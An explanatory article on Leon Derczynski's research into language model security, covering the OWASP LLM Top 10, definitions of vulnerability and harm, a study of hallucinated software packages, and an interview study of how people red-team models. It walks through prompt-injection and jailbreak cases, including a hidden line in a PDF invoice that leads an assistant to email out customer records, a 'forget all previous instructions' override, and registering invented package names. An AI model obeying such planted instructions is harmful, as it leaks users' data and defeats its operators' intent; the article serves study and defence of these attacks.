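# Leon Derczynski's research on language model security: the OWASP Top 10, harm taxonomies and the study of red teaming

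## Derczynski's work and the basic terms of LLM security

Leon Derczynski is a computer scientist who studies how large language models fail, especially when people attack them. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Derczynski is principal research scientist in LLM security at the chip maker NVIDIA and professor of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU). Nearly all of the research is joint work, and much of it concerns definitions. People were attacking language models, and companies were defending them, before the two sides agreed on what a "vulnerability" in such a model is or what "red teaming" one involves.

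The term "LLM security" has more than one meaning. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the open-source scanner for LLM weaknesses that Derczynski leads, defines it as the study of how LLMs fail in use, what conditions lead to the failures, and what can mitigate them. The paper adopts computer security's aim of preventing "malice, error, and mischance", so its definition includes accidents. The call for papers for LLMSEC, a 2025 workshop that Derczynski organised with two colleagues, is narrower and covers only failures that an adversary causes. The difference matters when someone has to decide whether a bad answer that nobody provoked should go to the security team.

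### From harmful text to language model security

Leon Derczynski has worked in natural language processing since 2005, according to a conference speaker biography on InfoconDB. Derczynski previously held posts at the universities of Sheffield and Aarhus, the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington, according to the page *User:Leondz* from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Much of Derczynski's research before LLMs dealt with misinformation and online abuse, including work with Jeppe Nørregaard on a Danish dataset for checking factual claims.

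Derczynski joined NVIDIA in 2023 or shortly before. On 16 October 2023, OWASP (2023), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published version 1.1 of its list of LLM risks, and the credits gave only university affiliations for Derczynski. Ten days later, the launch message of ACL SIGSEC (2023) gave Derczynski's affiliation as "ITU Copenhagen / NVIDIA Corp". Derczynski had therefore joined NVIDIA by late October, and possibly before the OWASP list was published, since its credits may have been out of date. The following summer, in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Harang (2024) listed Derczynski in an NVIDIA group that had helped test and secure dozens of LLM systems.

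As of late 2026, Leon Derczynski's biographical page at NVIDIA lists both his post at the company and his professorship in Copenhagen. It also lists a place on the core team of the OWASP list and work with MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Sources differ slightly on his Copenhagen title, as the university's news pages still described him as an "associate professor" in January 2025.

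SIGSEC, the ACL's special interest group on NLP security, is the main institution Derczynski has helped build. Its founders proposed it on 21 July 2023, with Derczynski as president, Muhao Chen as secretary and Jekaterina Novikova as expert adviser. It began with a mailing list and a series of online talks. In the first talk, John X. Morris discussed how much of a text an attacker can recover from a model's numerical representation of it. The group's first workshop, in Vienna on 1 August 2025, accepted 16 of 34 submissions. In the introduction to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025), the three organisers explain that such a group is needed because language researchers are not necessarily experts in security, nor security professionals in computational linguistics. They add that companies see advanced attacks and deflect them quickly without sharing the details, while universities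 find new classes of attack and analyse them in depth. The workshop also invited "war stories", informal accounts of real investigations, which are common at security conferences but unusual at linguistics ones.

The link between the older and newer research is clearest in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane, Vidgen and Derczynski, 2022), published before ChatGPT was released. The paper discusses how researchers should deal with text that can hurt people, including the researchers themselves. It classifies harms along three axes: the type of harm, such as misinformation, hate speech or racial stereotypes; whether the researcher sought the material; and who is harmed. On the second axis, someone training a hate speech classifier can prepare for hate speech, while someone scraping the web to train a grammar tool may come across the same sentences unprepared.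 Those harmed may be the people whom the data represents or misrepresents, the people who handle it, or the people who later read about it.

Much of the paper is practical. Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to brief the team beforehand, check in with annotators often, use dummy text while building the software and real data only for training, and have psychological support in place. A checklist called HarmCheck lets researchers report what they did. The paper's analysis of harm also applies, with little change, to LLM security, where anyone who tests a model has to decide which of its outputs count as failures. Kirk and colleagues hold that whether a text does harm depends on who wrote it, whom it addresses, who encounters it and in what setting. They call harmful content an "open class", meaning that no list of its varieties can be complete. They also doubt that raters are interchangeable,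 citing a survey by Costello and colleagues in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did.

The 2022 paper focused on the research process and mostly set aside deployed models because others were already studying them. A year later, Kirk and Derczynski took up deployment with five co-authors in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. By then, people could get harmful text from a model on request instead of having to come across it in a dataset, and some were working hard to make models produce it.

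### How an LLM application is put together

Most people use language models through applications, and many of the security problems come from how the application connects the model to other things. In one ordinary design, a furniture shop might rent access to a model and have a developer write a program around it, creating a customer-service assistant that can read documents and send email.

When a customer writes in about a chair that arrived broken, the customer service program assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, the instructions an application's developer gives the model before the user's input. Here the developer instructs the model to be polite, discuss only orders and returns, and never disclose one customer's details to another. The customer's message comes next. A search component then adds documents that seem relevant, in this case the returns policy, the order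 record and a PDF invoice that the customer attached. The model produces its output from the whole text, and part of that output is the reply the customer sees.

Some of the model's output may be a request to use a tool, a function in ordinary software that the developer allows the model to call. To send an email, the model produces a line that names the email tool, an address and a message, and the program sends it. The program can also pass output to other software, for example by writing a summary of the complaint into the shop's database or displaying it on a web page for staff. If that software accepts the output without checking it, a fault in the model's text becomes a fault in the database or the page. OWASP added a diagram of this kind of data flow to its list in October 2023, and Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM update bridges the gap between app sec* (2023) identifies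 the connection between an application's interface and the model as one of the places where attacks can enter.

The developer's rules, the customer's complaint and a stranger's PDF all reach the model as text. A developer can mark off one part from another, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them differently. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, calls this the fundamental security weakness of LLMs, because there is no rigorous way to separate instructions from data, so anything the model reads may act as an instruction. Conventional software separates the two much better. A well-written database program, for example, treats a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command. At the end of 2025, *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of research methods in LLM security, still listed the confusion of commands with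 data among the models' known failings.

### Attacks, weaknesses and damage

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its makers meant to prevent. The word comes from early iPhones, which owners "jailbroke" to change the background image or install pirated software. A customer of the furniture shop jailbreaks the assistant by persuading it to explain how to make napalm, perhaps by asking it to play a chemist in a film script. The shop's own rules matter little here, because the company that trained the model meant it to refuse this request everywhere.

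Prompt injection occurs when an application passes untrusted text to a model and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose that the PDF invoice contains a line in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to email the last fifty order records to an outside address. The program extracts the text, the model produces a call to the email tool, and the tool sends the records. Attackers can hide instructions in other ways too, and Derczynski and colleagues describe characters that do not appear on a screen but that a model may still interpret. This kind of injection is called indirect, because the attacker only has to send the shop a document and never has to talk to the assistant. A member of staff who opened the conversation would have done nothing wrong. In direct injection, the user types the offending instruction, for instance by telling the assistant to forget its rules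 and approve a full refund. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and writers in the field do not always distinguish the two. The safest way to tell them apart is by whose intention the attack defeats. Injection defeats the application developer's intention and jailbreaking defeats that of the model's maker, though one message can do both.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, or in the system around it, that can be exploited or lead to damage. The invoice case has at least two. The model follows an instruction from a document, and the program lets the model send any data to any address. The shop probably cannot repair the first, since it does not train the model, but it can repair the second in an afternoon by allowing email only to the address on the customer's account. *Agentic AI and Security* makes the broader point that the danger comes from combining access to sensitive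 data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The assistant as described has all three, and removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft.

The definition given here is slightly wider than the usual one in computer security, which requires an adversary who can exploit the weakness. Derczynski and colleagues call the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous". Following Wallace and colleagues, they treat an attack as a conflict between what the application's builder wants and what a user or an outside document asks for, so identifying an attack requires knowing what the builder wanted. If the assistant writes a customer a rude limerick, the shop may be embarrassed or delighted, and examining the model would not show which. A data leak is much easier to classify, but only because nearly every builder would have the same policy on it.

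Harm is damage to a person or group that follows from a model's output, as distinct from the weakness that allowed the output. The email loophole might exist for a year without hurting anyone. The harm begins when a fraudster uses the stolen records to trick a customer out of money. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as when the assistant gives the wrong load limit for a shelf and the shelf falls on somebody. Kirk and colleagues used the word more broadly in 2022, for harmful content as well as its effects. That suits a paper about hate speech, which they regard as a harm in itself. The narrower sense is more useful for security work because the weakness and the damage require different evidence. A tester can demonstrate a leak in a laboratory, but learning whom it would hurt, and how badly, takes knowledge of the shop and its customers.

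A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, run in the same way on different models. The shop's developer might collect 500 invoices with hidden instructions and count how often the assistant emails an outside address. If it does so 40 times, the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted output, is 8 per cent. The developer can use this rate to compare two models, but it becomes less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues observe that attackers keep inventing new methods, while defenders have an incentive to score well on the known ones whether or not their defences generalise. A low rate on 500 known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant would handle a new one.

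### Red teams, and the arrival of ChatGPT

Red teamers look for new ways to attack a system. The term comes from military war games, in which the red team plays the enemy and the blue team defends. The purpose was to improve the plan under attack. Guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, which Derczynski and colleagues cite, includes aims such as challenging assumptions and finding flaws in logic, as well as stress testing. Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which they attack an organisation's systems with its consent, and machine learning researchers later took it up. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, called for rigorous standards for red-team testing before systems were released, but nobody had yet settled what testing a language model should involve.

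Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, note a consensus in computer security that a red team needs a definite target goal. But people who probe language models often have no goal beyond seeing what will happen. A working definition of LLM red teaming is deliberately trying to make a language model fail in order to learn where it fails, though the exact definition is disputed. NVIDIA's February 2025 post *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes it from benchmarking by its focus on exploration and novelty.

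Attacks on machine learning are much older than ChatGPT. Years earlier, researchers had shown that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make an image classifier label it an ostrich. Others had planted hidden triggers in earlier kinds of language model. These attacks took programming and some mathematics, while attacks that needed little skill, such as disguising a forbidden word to get past a spam filter, usually had minor consequences. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone could use a capable model through a chat window, and people without those skills could attack it there with ordinary sentences and some persistence.

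Inie and colleagues recall that people exposed failures within hours of each major company's release of a new model, mostly by posting screenshots on Twitter and Reddit. A few enthusiasts kept collections of working attacks, which the companies' own developers consulted. There is also some experimental support for the idea that attackers no longer needed training. Inie and colleagues summarise a user study by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, in which people without computational training or LLM expertise could jailbreak models effectively. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often, so skill still helped, though people could acquire it by reading other people's prompts. In ITU Copenhagen's *New ITU research analyses attacks on Large Language Models*, from January 2025, Derczynski called the manipulation of these models "a brand-new human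 activity" that needed a definition before anyone could discuss it.

Since then, Derczynski has pursued three questions. The first is what counts as a vulnerability in a system whose proper behaviour depends on its owner's wishes. Derczynski has worked on this with the volunteers behind the OWASP list, which ranks the ten most critical risks in LLM applications. The second is what red teaming is, now that hobbyists do it as well as hired professionals. Derczynski, Nanna Inie and Jonathan Stray studied this through interviews, using grounded theory, a method that builds a theory from interviews or observations instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. The third is how to judge what red teamers find, and in particular whether a given failure would hurt anyone in a given deployment. Attempts to answer it include risk cards, which are structured descriptions of single ways a language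 model can cause harm, and the hazard categories of MLCommons.

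## What counts as a vulnerability in the OWASP Top 10

### How volunteers made the first list

The OWASP list for LLM applications began with a month of brainstorming. By OWASP's account in version 1.1 (October 2023), nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors, wrote up 43 distinct threats. The team cut these to ten in several rounds of voting, and small groups then revised each entry and put it out for public review. The introduction calls the 43 proposals "threats" and the final ten "vulnerabilities" but doesn't explain how they differ, so readers have to infer from the entries what OWASP means by a vulnerability.

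Two of the ten entries, Prompt Injection (first) and Model Denial of Service (fourth), concern a model's input. Model Denial of Service covers requests that use so much computing power that the service slows down or the owner's bill rises. Training Data Poisoning (third) means tampering with the text a model learns from. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (fifth) covers borrowed models, datasets and code libraries, and Insecure Plugin Design (seventh) covers the add-ons a model can call.

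Insecure Output Handling (second) is the failure to check what a model produces before other software acts on it. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a chat feature turns users' requests into database commands, and it deletes every table when a user asks it to. Sensitive Information Disclosure (sixth) also shows up in the output, though its cause may be private data in the training text. Excessive Agency (eighth) is largely a matter of what the model is permitted to do, and Model Theft (tenth) of who is permitted to access it. Overreliance (ninth) occurs when users trust the output too much.

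The entries in the Top 10 describe different kinds of thing. Injection, poisoning, denial of service and theft are things an attacker does, disclosure is a result, overreliance is a habit, and the other four are weaknesses. Developers can still use the list as a checklist, since each entry comes with preventive measures, but the mix makes it harder to count incidents because a single event can fall under several entries. For example, if a hidden line in an invoice makes a shop's assistant email out its order records, the event is prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure.

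Excessive Agency is probably the most carefully defined of the ten. OWASP traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer chooses a plugin that can send messages as well as read them, and a malicious incoming email causes the model to send spam from the user's account. This could not have happened if the plugin could only read mail, if it had read-only access to the mailbox, or if the user had to press "send". OWASP's notion of a vulnerability does not require an attacker, since the entry applies whatever the cause of the model's behaviour, including simple error.

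### Derczynski's part

NVIDIA's biography lists Derczynski as a member of the core team, but version 1.1 names no authors for individual entries, so it does not show which ones, if any, Derczynski led or drafted. Its advice on Training Data Poisoning, which recommends red teaming and vulnerability scanning, links to garak. Derczynski's third place in a citation of the list indicates little about the size of the contribution, because the names after the first two are in alphabetical order.

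Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…* that Steve Wilson, who founded the project, and Rock Lambros led the 2026 edition. OWASP's announcement (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" without listing them, so it does not show whether Derczynski had a role.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Version 1.1 defines direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, a malicious user overwriting or revealing the system prompt. This definition fits one of OWASP's scenarios, in which a user tells a support chatbot to "forget all previous instructions" and then has it query private data.

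The definition fits other cases less well. A person can jailbreak a model that has no system prompt to overwrite or reveal, for example by persuading it to give instructions for making napalm. Conversely, a user who gets a shop's assistant to recite its system prompt has gone against the shop's wishes, but may not have produced anything the model's maker meant to prevent.

The remedies differ too. Most of OWASP's advice on prompt injection limits what a manipulated model can do, by giving it only the access it needs, requiring a person to approve sensitive actions, marking off outside content, and treating the model as an untrusted user. These measures would protect the shop's order records but do almost nothing about the napalm recipe, because the text itself is the problem and the model can produce it without access to anything. A developer who treated the two as one problem could follow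 most of the advice and still have an assistant that anyone can jailbreak.

A later paper Derczynski co-wrote, *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), names prompt injection and jailbreaking as two separate risks when it describes what most LLM security research has studied. He is the third of its four authors. The 2026 OWASP edition, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, describes injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Under this wording, whether an input counts as injection depends on what the developer intended, regardless of what happens to the system prompt.

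### Whether overreliance is a vulnerability

Overreliance is the hardest entry to fit under any definition of a vulnerability. In version 1.1, it occurs when people or systems trust wrong output without checking it and damage follows. The same wrong answer is harmless to a reader who checks it. It therefore seems odd to call overreliance a weakness in the software, and a security team cannot fix users' behavior with a patch.

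One of OWASP's own scenarios shows why it might be included. A developer asks a model for coding help, and the model recommends a package, which is ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry. No such package existed until an attacker registered one under that name. The developer trusts the recommendation and installs the attacker's code.

This attack depends on a model that invents names, a registry that lets almost anybody claim an unused one, and a developer who doesn't check. The attacker can prepare by asking a popular model similar questions many times and noting which invented names recur. There is thus an adversary with a weakness to exploit, which meets even the strict definition of a vulnerability used in computer security. Part of the weakness is the developer's trust, but the company that makes the coding tool can address another part by checking names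 before displaying them.

Other scenarios under the same heading are much weaker examples. In one, a model plagiarises without anyone intending it, and the organisation that publishes the text loses trust and may face a copyright claim. This is a failure of quality control, since nobody attacked anything. If it counts as a vulnerability, so does nearly every consequential mistake a model makes, and the term no longer helps a security team decide what to work on. Overreliance is better understood as a condition that makes some model errors exploitable. The invented package is one such error, so it does count as a vulnerability.

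### How often models invent packages

Krishna and colleagues measured the model's part in this attack. Arjun Krishna was at the University of Waterloo, and his coauthors Erick Galinkin, Derczynski and Jeffrey Martin were at NVIDIA. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and several from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, on requests for code in Python, JavaScript and Rust. They combined seven ways of asking with 13 programming tasks and used garak to put each request to each model five times, which gave 455 responses per model and language.

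A program then extracted the package names from each response and compared them with the main registry for that language. The researchers counted a package as invented if it was missing from the registry or if someone had first registered it after the model's training data ended. The second condition matters because an attacker may already have registered an invented name, which would otherwise count as a real package.

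Every model invented packages. The share of responses with at least one invented package ranged from 0.22 per cent (1 of 455), for NVIDIA's Nemotron version of Llama in both JavaScript and Rust, to 46.15 per cent (210 of 455), for IBM's Granite 3.0 in Python. The averages were 14.73 per cent for JavaScript, 23.14 per cent for Python and 24.74 per cent for Rust.

JavaScript's lower rate may reflect the size of its registry rather than greater safety. The registry held about 3.4 million packages in January 2025, compared with about 605,000 for Python and 170,000 for Rust. Krishna and colleagues point out that an arbitrary name is more likely to match an existing package in a larger registry. A model could therefore generate an arbitrary name that matches a real but unrelated package, and pass the test. A malicious package could also pass, because the method does not check for malicious packages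 that were already registered when the model was trained.

Larger models invented packages less often, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and rate. The reported p-value of 0.00114 is consistent with 33 independent results, but these appear to be three results from each of 11 models, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming ability, correlated more strongly with the rate, at −0.79, and the paper suggests using them as a rough guide to the risk. Models built for coding had a higher average rate than the others, 26.9 per cent against 13.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes them as more prone to the problem.

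These rates do not describe everyday programming. Some of the tasks were ordinary, such as parsing XML, but others involved obscure technology that a model has little information about, such as drawing a schematic on a "Tektronics 4051". The models also date from around 2024. The study did not measure how often developers install what a model recommends, which is what "overreliance" refers to. It shows that attackers have an opportunity, but not how much harm results.

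As a defence, Krishna and colleagues propose that a coding tool keep a list of the packages that existed before its model's training data ended, and flag any suggestion that isn't on it. A security engineer has already tried another approach, registering a harmless package called "arangodb" in Ruby's package registry with a description warning anyone who found it that they had failed to check ChatGPT's code.

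### The 2026 ranking

OWASP published a new edition in early August 2026. The table follows the order in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and the last column gives each entry's nearest counterpart in version 1.1.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | Nearest entry in version 1.1 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Prompt Injection (1) |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure (6) |
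| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Excessive Agency (8) |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (5) |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Training Data Poisoning (3) |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Model Denial of Service (4) |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Overreliance (9) |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | None |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | None |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Insecure Output Handling (2) |

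By 2025, Misinformation had replaced Overreliance on the list, which moved the emphasis from the user's trust to the model's error. According to Invicti, the 2025 entry still dealt mostly with people believing fluent text. The 2026 version also covers software that acts on a wrong answer with no person in between, as when a coding assistant reports a nonexistent flaw and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. This partly resolves the old difficulty, because acting on unchecked output is a design fault that the program's developer can correct.

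Excessive Agency's higher ranking reflects the spread of agents, LLM systems that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the new ranking. He told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that restricting what an AI system can do also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That seems more a reason to grant permissions carefully than to rank the risk lower. But it does show that how much access is excessive depends on what the owner wants the system to do.

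### Why the vote and the incidents disagree

Earlier editions were based only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Its classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, Wilson told ReversingLabs. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter. In its announcement, OWASP mentions only "thousands" of incidents and does not give the weights. The project's leaders explained that one noisy year of data should be able to move an entry but not overturn the practitioners' collective judgement.

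Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and twelfth by incidents. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), a post apparently by Lambros, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 for the overall agreement between the two measures. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both chance-level and moderate agreement.

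The post adds that the expert judgement came from a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. Other accounts, including the project leaders', refer to the judgement of hundreds. Both may be right if hundreds worked on the document and about 29 answered the survey, but then three-quarters of the ranking depends on those few answers.

It is also unclear how the two measures produced the final order. A weighted average of ranks would give prompt injection 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agree on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If it ranked second on both, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks or used discretion in ordering the top entries.

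Reporting bias could explain much of the gap. Public vulnerability databases are designed to record a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, which the vendor can fix. RockCyber argues that prompt injection does not fit this form because the model is working as designed, but on untrustworthy text, so the vendor has no patch to issue and may not agree that anything is broken. The way incidents were classified may add to the bias. If the classifiers gave each incident only one label, they could easily have put data theft through injection under disclosure. Another 1,075 records, about 14 per cent of the total, contained too little information to classify.

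OWASP's report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, offers a different explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible but hard to test, because a minor risk would also produce a low count. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If defence is keeping the numbers down, most of it must therefore be happening in the systems around the models. The argument from missing reports is stronger, because it is based on how the databases work and requires no assumption about how well defences perform.

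By contrast, misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Invicti concludes that practitioners underestimate it. The choice of databases may also have contributed to the gap. A vulnerability database lists weaknesses even if they have harmed nobody. A harm database records damage whether or not a security weakness caused it, so it is the natural place for a published falsehood that hurt somebody. Adding the two kinds of record together gives a total that measures neither vulnerability nor harm, and an entry's rank then depends partly on how many records came from each kind of database.

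Wilson recalled that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, an old database attack that careful programming can largely prevent, but he now regards prompt injection as unavoidable. The 2026 edition therefore advises developers to design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" even if the model is fooled, and to stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled. On this view, the weakness a developer is responsible for is whatever a fooled model can reach, such as the furniture shop's unrestricted email tool.

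### Ranked lists and catalogues of cases

Developers can use a ranked list to decide which kinds of problem to consider first, but not to determine whether a particular product has any of them. A catalogue such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, records individual cases instead. Version 1.1 of the OWASP list includes AVID among its contributors' affiliations.

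*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a catalogue that draws on AVID and many other sources. Each entry has a stable number, at least one link to evidence, and fields for the affected product, the severity and the date. An entry can carry several OWASP labels, so the theft of order records through a poisoned invoice can be listed under more than one category. The catalogue keeps old cases when new ones are added, whereas a top ten drops any entry that falls to eleventh place.

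The catalogue leaves out bias and unfairness unless there is also a security element, such as stolen data. Its "incidents" include attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and it has one entry for every probe in garak, each of which tests for a class of attack. The file therefore mixes things that could go wrong with a model with breaches that happened to someone, so anyone who counts the entries to find the most common risks will include some attacks that have no known victim.

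## The interview study of how people red-team language models

Catalogues of language model vulnerabilities give little information about how people found each weakness. Inie and colleagues cite this gap as their reason for interviewing 28 people who attacked LLMs. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. A first version of the paper appeared in November 2023, and *PLOS One* published the final version in January 2025.

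In the first version, Inie and colleagues credit the idea and the interviews to Derczynski and Inie, the coding of the transcripts to all three authors, and the analysis and theory to Inie alone. That would make the study's definition of red teaming mainly Inie's work.

### How the interviews became a theory

Derczynski and Inie first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, on Twitter, Slack and Discord, and then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, software engineers, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Some belonged to a company's professional red team, though few such teams for LLMs existed yet.

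The video calls lasted 1,603 minutes in total, or about 57 minutes per person. The interviewers did not explain the aims of the study until the debriefing. After the first interview, they began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples made the conversation more productive.

The researchers read the interview transcripts and tagged any passage that seemed interesting, which produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages. They then grouped the tags into 16 categories, plus one for leftovers. For example, "fun", "flow" and "motivation; curiosity" went under motivation, while "prompt management" and "responsible disclosure" went under knowledge management. Finally, they reviewed the categories and interviews and organized the main categories into the causes, setting, strategies and consequences of red teaming.

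In grounded theory, researchers start their analysis while they are still interviewing, so they can notice when new conversations stop changing the categories. Inie and colleagues stopped recruiting at this point, called saturation. They add that the community of people who openly published jailbreaks was fairly small. Saturation is a good reason to think that more people from the same circles would have repeated what the first 28 said, but it does not show what people outside those circles would have said.

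The coding had few cross-checks. Two or three authors tagged five of the interviews together, and a single author tagged each of the other 23, with Inie doing the last 13. One of the coders had also been an interviewee. Inie and colleagues do not name this person, but they thank Jonathan Stray among the participants, so it was almost certainly Stray. Derczynski and Inie invited this interviewee to join the coding, citing the person's knowledge of societal questions. They had already tagged the interview by then, so the interviewee was not the first to interpret their own words, but did help to settle what the tags meant for everyone else.

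### Five features of the activity

The researchers asked participants what they called their activity and found little agreement. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and four said prompt injection. Others preferred gaming, hacking, jailbreaking or "exploitation of models", and participants mentioned at least 18 further terms, including scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. One person answered with a picture. The researchers had not set out to study "red teaming", but they chose the term "LLM red teaming" because they thought it best fitted five features they found in the interviews.

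The first feature is limit-seeking. Participants most often spoke of the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass, and next most often as an object to push into a corner. One participant distinguished prompt engineering, getting a model to do what you want, from red teaming, getting it to do something you want but its creators do not. This description of red teaming is close to the usual meaning of a jailbreak.

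The activity is also non-malicious, in that no participant expressed a wish to do harm or break the law. The first version of the paper called this feature "vanilla attacks", after one participant's remark that "lots of harm is done in pretty vanilla kind of attacks". The phrase fits badly, because "vanilla" there means ordinary, and an ordinary attack can still be malicious. The final version drops the phrase and relies on what participants said about their own intentions.

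In the study, "manual" means that a person, not a program, writes the prompts. One participant called this manual process "AI red teaming" and thought it different in spirit from red teaming in cybersecurity.

The fourth feature, team effort, refers to an informal network more than an organised team. Participants took ideas from one another's posts and were careful to give credit. Even those on professional red teams had gone to Twitter to collect methods, after their academic framework proved of little use against a system that output text. One participant thought the active Twitter community was a dozen people at most.

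The last feature is the "alchemist mindset", a willingness to try things without knowing why they work. One participant compared the available techniques to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. The same person thought that talk of spells and demons stopped people from believing their own theories about the models. Inie told the psychology news site PsyPost that more senior interviewees were more likely to use such language (Dolan, 2025, *LLM red teamers*).

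### Motives, goals and missing records

Most participants attacked models in their own time, and most did it for fun. Curiosity was another common motive, and one person described spending an hour or two on trial and error without having meant to start. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested these systems in public, though several doubted that the offensive output that got the most press attention was the most harmful kind. Some had external reasons: it was their job, they hoped it would become their job, or they enjoyed the attention a good screenshot brought.

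The paper separates motives from goals, which are the specific things a person tries to achieve. Some participants played games with a fixed objective, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. Others wanted material for posts, articles or art. Other goals resembled those of a conventional security test, such as finding leaked secrets, bias, toxic language and false statements. Much of the play had no fixed goal.

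A single attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the model's outputs. They relied on memory and on notes scattered across apps and documents. One participant kept a spreadsheet that scored models against each other. Many of the others said they should be more disciplined, but there was no public standard to follow. Much of what the community knew therefore existed only as screenshots, which can prove that a failure happened but seldom show how many attempts came before it.

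### Twelve strategies in five families

To classify the attacks, the researchers went back to 190 passages tagged "strategy" and 134 tagged "tool". They sorted these into 35 techniques, mostly keeping the participants' names for them. They then grouped the techniques into 12 strategies and five families, which the researchers named themselves. One technique appears under two strategies, so there are 34 distinct techniques.

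Language strategies change the written form of a request. Rhetorical strategies use persuasion that people use on each other. Possible-worlds strategies set up an environment with different rules. Fictionalizing strategies are less sweeping and draw on familiar genres, stories and characters. Stratagems exploit knowledge of how the models work or differ from one another. The language family is the largest, with 15 of the 35 entries.

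Inie and colleagues say that many of the techniques they saw no longer work on the most popular models, partly because the community shared them so openly that developers could block them. Participants watched attacks stop working from week to week during the study. Inie and colleagues expect the strategies to outlast the techniques, and the later history of prompt injection supports this. Prompt injection still headed the OWASP list in 2026, although one participant had wondered whether it had lasted only from early to late 2022, since the classic wording seemed to fail against a newer model.

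The authors found that most of the categories in other researchers' later classifications overlapped with their own, and they take this as confirmation. The overlap suggests that the five families are not just a quirk of 28 interviews, though it is weaker evidence than it looks if the later researchers collected prompts from the same online communities. The interviews add the reasoning behind an attack, which a collection of prompts does not contain. The study did not test whether that reasoning helps defenders anticipate new attacks.

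### Findings or selection criteria

Several of the five features follow from how the researchers chose whom and what to study, which makes it harder to tell what the features establish. "Manual" is the clearest case. The researchers cite several efforts to automate red teaming but set them aside because, they write, "we were interested in the manual processes". Because the study leaves out automated attacks, it cannot show that red teaming is manual.

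Derczynski's other work doesn't restrict the term to manual work either. In 2023 he published a post with "Automatic Red Teaming" in its title, and the name of the automated scanner garak stands for "Generative AI Red-Teaming and Assessment Kit". In the interview study, Derczynski and his co-authors argue that red teaming loses some of its craft when people reduce it to an automated process. That may well be right, and it is a reason to value manual work, but it doesn't settle what the term covers.

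The term "non-malicious" has a similar problem. The researchers recruited people who posted their attacks in public, and they concede that a participant would be unlikely to confess to a crime. They also say that an attack nobody shares openly would fall outside their definition, and that red teaming is inherently the work of "ethical hackers". This makes the absence of malice part of what "red teaming" means. Military usage is a good precedent, since a military red team is on the same side as the people it attacks. But the interviews then provide no evidence about the motives of people who attack language models in general, because a fraudster who used all 35 techniques would not count as a red teamer.

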